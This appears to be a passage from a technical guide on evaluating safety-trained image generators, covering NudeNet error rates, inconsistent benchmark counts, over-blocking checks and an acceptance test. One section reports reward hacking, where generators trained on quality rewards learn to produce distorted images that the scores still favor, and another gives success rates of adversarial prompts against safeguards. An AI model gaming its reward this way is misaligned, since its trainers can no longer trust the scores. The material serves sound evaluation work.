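The flagged images look the same in both cases, so detecting the change requires reviewing the unflagged ones. Han and colleagues inspected ShieldDiff's flagged images after an attack and found only false alarms, but this couldn't show how much nudity NudeNet had missed.

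When the flagged share is low, the false alarm rate matters just as much. With a miss rate of 10%, lowering the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% raises the estimate from 1.1% to 2.2%, and raising it to 3% lowers the estimate to zero. A negative estimate means that either chance has distorted the flagged share or the error rates don't apply to these images. With 1,000 images, chance alone gives the 1.1% estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 2.3%.

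*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that NudeNet missed 21.06% and 24.78% of the nudity in two image collections, and 11.94% in a set of generated images with simpler content. Its overall accuracy was between 74.68% and 78.31%. These figures are a reasonable starting point for the original generator, but training can change them, so the trainer has to measure the rates of misses and false alarms again on the trained generator's images.

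### Why the same model has different I2P counts

Kumar and colleagues report 646 NudeNet detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the I2P prompts, and Vysotskyi and colleagues report 743. Both used a threshold of 0.6 and the same eight body-part classes. Female breasts account for 83 of the 97 extra detections. Neither paper explains the difference, but the random seeds, the sampler's settings and the version of NudeNet can all affect the count.

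The 743 also seems to come from earlier work. *RealEra* (2024) lists the same count for every body part, the same CLIP score, and identical rows for several competing methods. Copying figures saves computation, but one table can then mix results from different test conditions. For example, Vysotskyi and colleagues list 160 detections for the Receler method, whereas Kumar and colleagues list 115. Copying can also introduce or preserve mistakes. Both papers give the same body-part counts for AdvUnlearn, which add up to 23, but Vysotskyi and colleagues print a total of 28.

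Totals differ even more when papers count different things:

| Source | Unmodified generator | All detections | Armpits, bellies and feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 342 |
| Vysotskyi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 | 381 |
| *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 209 | Not counted |
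| *ScaleErasure* (2026) | An autoregressive model | 1,042 | 711 |

The count of 209 uses a threshold of 0.75 and leaves out armpits, bellies and feet. Removing those three classes from the count by Kumar and colleagues would reduce it from 646 to 304. The stricter threshold and other setup differences account for the remaining difference of 95. The 209 includes 49 male genitals but only 11 male chests, almost the reverse of the other two papers' results for this model, so the paper's two columns may be swapped.

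The autoregressive model, which builds a picture in stages of increasing resolution, has the highest total mainly because NudeNet found 485 armpits. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also counts armpits, bellies and feet as nudity. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) instead counts the images in which NudeNet finds female breasts, an anus, or male or female genitals with a confidence of at least 0.7. A count of images is easier to interpret than a count of body parts, since one picture of a nude person can add four or five body parts to the total.

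*TEA* (2026) uses a fairer procedure. It generates one image for each of the benchmark's 4,703 prompts, using the benchmark's seeds, and reports the percentage reduction in detections from its own run of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its method left 8 detections, a reduction of more than 99%, so the baseline must have had more than 800.

The percentage reduction in detections still depends on which body parts are counted. Across all classes, SafeDiffusion-R1 and the critic-guided model each reduced detections by about 95%, and *FlowErase-RL* reduced them by 91%. For female breasts, genitals and buttocks alone, the reductions were 99% for SafeDiffusion-R1, 92% for the critic-guided model and 86% for *FlowErase-RL*. The first two methods looked equal across all classes only because so many of the detections were of armpits, bellies and feet.

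A fair comparison requires running every model, including the exact version that training started from, with the same prompts, seeds, sampler, detector version, threshold and classes. Saving the images makes it easy to add another judge later. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) rescored images that a vision-language model had already judged, using NudeNet for nudity, at a threshold of 0.8 to reduce false alarms, and Q16 for other harms. The paper cautions that judges may disagree because their severity thresholds differ, and that a low flagged rate doesn't show that the images still fit their prompts.

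### Signs of trouble

A generator can pass every safety detector and still be a poor product. Each of the following problems needs its own check:

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| Blank, blurred or masked images | View a random sample, and measure CLIP similarity to a clean version of each unsafe prompt |
| A clothed stranger whatever the prompt | Shuffle the images from several unsafe prompts, and ask people to match them to the prompts |
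| Lost diversity | Draw ten images per prompt, and compare their average similarity with that of the original generator's images |
| Distorted bodies and objects | Ask people to compare images from both generators, or use a judge built to find such faults |
| Over-blocking | Test harmless prompts about people, bathing, swimwear and medicine, and count the answers that avoid the subject |

Han and colleagues found several of these problems in methods that don't use reinforcement learning. ESD produced something like a wood texture for many prompts. Selective Amnesia and SalUn often produced a clothed person unrelated to the prompt.

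SafeGen also masked its pictures for "beautiful woman" and for a bath scene whose prompt explicitly ruled out nudity. Yet its CLIP score on everyday COCO captions was almost the same as the original generator's. Few ordinary captions are borderline cases under a nudity policy, so a good average score on them can hide serious over-blocking.

Training logs can show early signs of a collapse into meaningless pictures. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded images only for not matching unsafe prompts, the gradients spiked early in training, but they remained stable in all the other runs.

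### Artifacts that rewards overlook

Distorted images are harder to detect because common quality scores often favor them. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with three rewards: a human preference score, an object detector, and a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt. They used each reward alone and also combined the first two. Training on a single reward mainly improved the scores most similar to that reward, while others fell. The preference score led to oversaturated colors, and the other two rewards led to simpler, less varied scenes. Every version produced structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

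Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that people had marked as containing artifacts. The table shows how often several rewards gave the clean image the higher score. Ties count as half right, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
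| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Human preference score | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

The aesthetic score did worse than guessing, so its rise after ShieldDiff's training is not evidence that the model's images are free of such faults.

Hong and colleagues built a judge called ArtifactReward from Qwen2.5-VL. They ask it whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probability of "no" as the score. They needed only about 200 labeled images, because they used them to improve the wording of the question and left the model's weights unchanged. When they added ArtifactReward to the human preference score in training, GPT-4o's ratings of the smaller Janus-Pro model on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58 for realism and fell from 0.61 to 0.55 for aesthetics.

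None of these runs used a safety reward, and Janus-Pro is not a diffusion model. But the problem probably extends to safety training, since a nudity detector isn't designed to penalize a clothed person with three arms. Anyone who adds ArtifactReward to the reward then needs a different judge, or people, to test for artifacts.

### Results on adversarial prompts

A low unsafe rate on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how a model handles prompts altered to defeat its safeguards. In the test by Vysotskyi and colleagues, the success rate rose from 9.10% to 74.57% for MACE and from 20.42% to 76.05% for ESD, but only to 9.67% for their own model. ShieldDiff's 3.3% comes from a different attack, so comparing it with the 9.67% doesn't show which of the two reward-trained models is more robust.

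The result also depends on whether the attack targets the particular safeguard. In the Q16 test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial changes to the prompts raised the share of images flagged for the unprotected generator but slightly lowered it for the controller. In a separate test with adaptive attacks, which target the safeguard, Q16 flagged between 28% and 35% of the controller's images.

### An acceptance test

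Before testing, the trainer should choose the model, prompts, seeds, detectors and pass marks, so that the results can't influence them. The checks that take the least effort come first, and a model that fails one doesn't need to go on to the next.

1. **Held-out detectors.** Run the original and trained generators on at least 1,000 unsafe prompts that were not in the training set, with the same seeds. Score the images with the reward's judge and at least two detectors that had no role in training or model selection. If the reward was based on CLIP, at least one of them should not be. Reject the model if a held-out detector shows a much smaller improvement than the reward's judge.
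2. **Human ratings.** Mix the images from both generators and hide which one made each. Ask several people to rate all the flagged images and a random sample of at least 300 unflagged ones from each generator. Use their ratings to estimate the unsafe share. If they find nothing unsafe among 300 unflagged images, the unsafe share of all unflagged images is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.
3. **Benign prompts.** Compare text alignment, GenEval and FID with the original generator's results. Include harmless prompts close to the policy's boundary, and run the checks for generic images, lost diversity, artifacts and over-blocking.
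4. **Categories outside the reward.** Test for violence, self-harm, hate and other harms that the reward didn't cover, with a judge suited to each. The SafeDiffusion-R1 variant with the fewest NudeNet detections did much worse on Q16 than the main version.
5. **Several seeds.** Repeat the training with at least three random seeds and put each model through the first four steps. Report the range as well as the average. If one run fails badly, the method is unreliable, even if another run produced an acceptable model.

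A trainer who changes the model after it fails a test should use new prompts for the next test. After several rounds of changes based on the same detector's results, that detector is effectively part of the training, so the trainer needs a new one for the final test.
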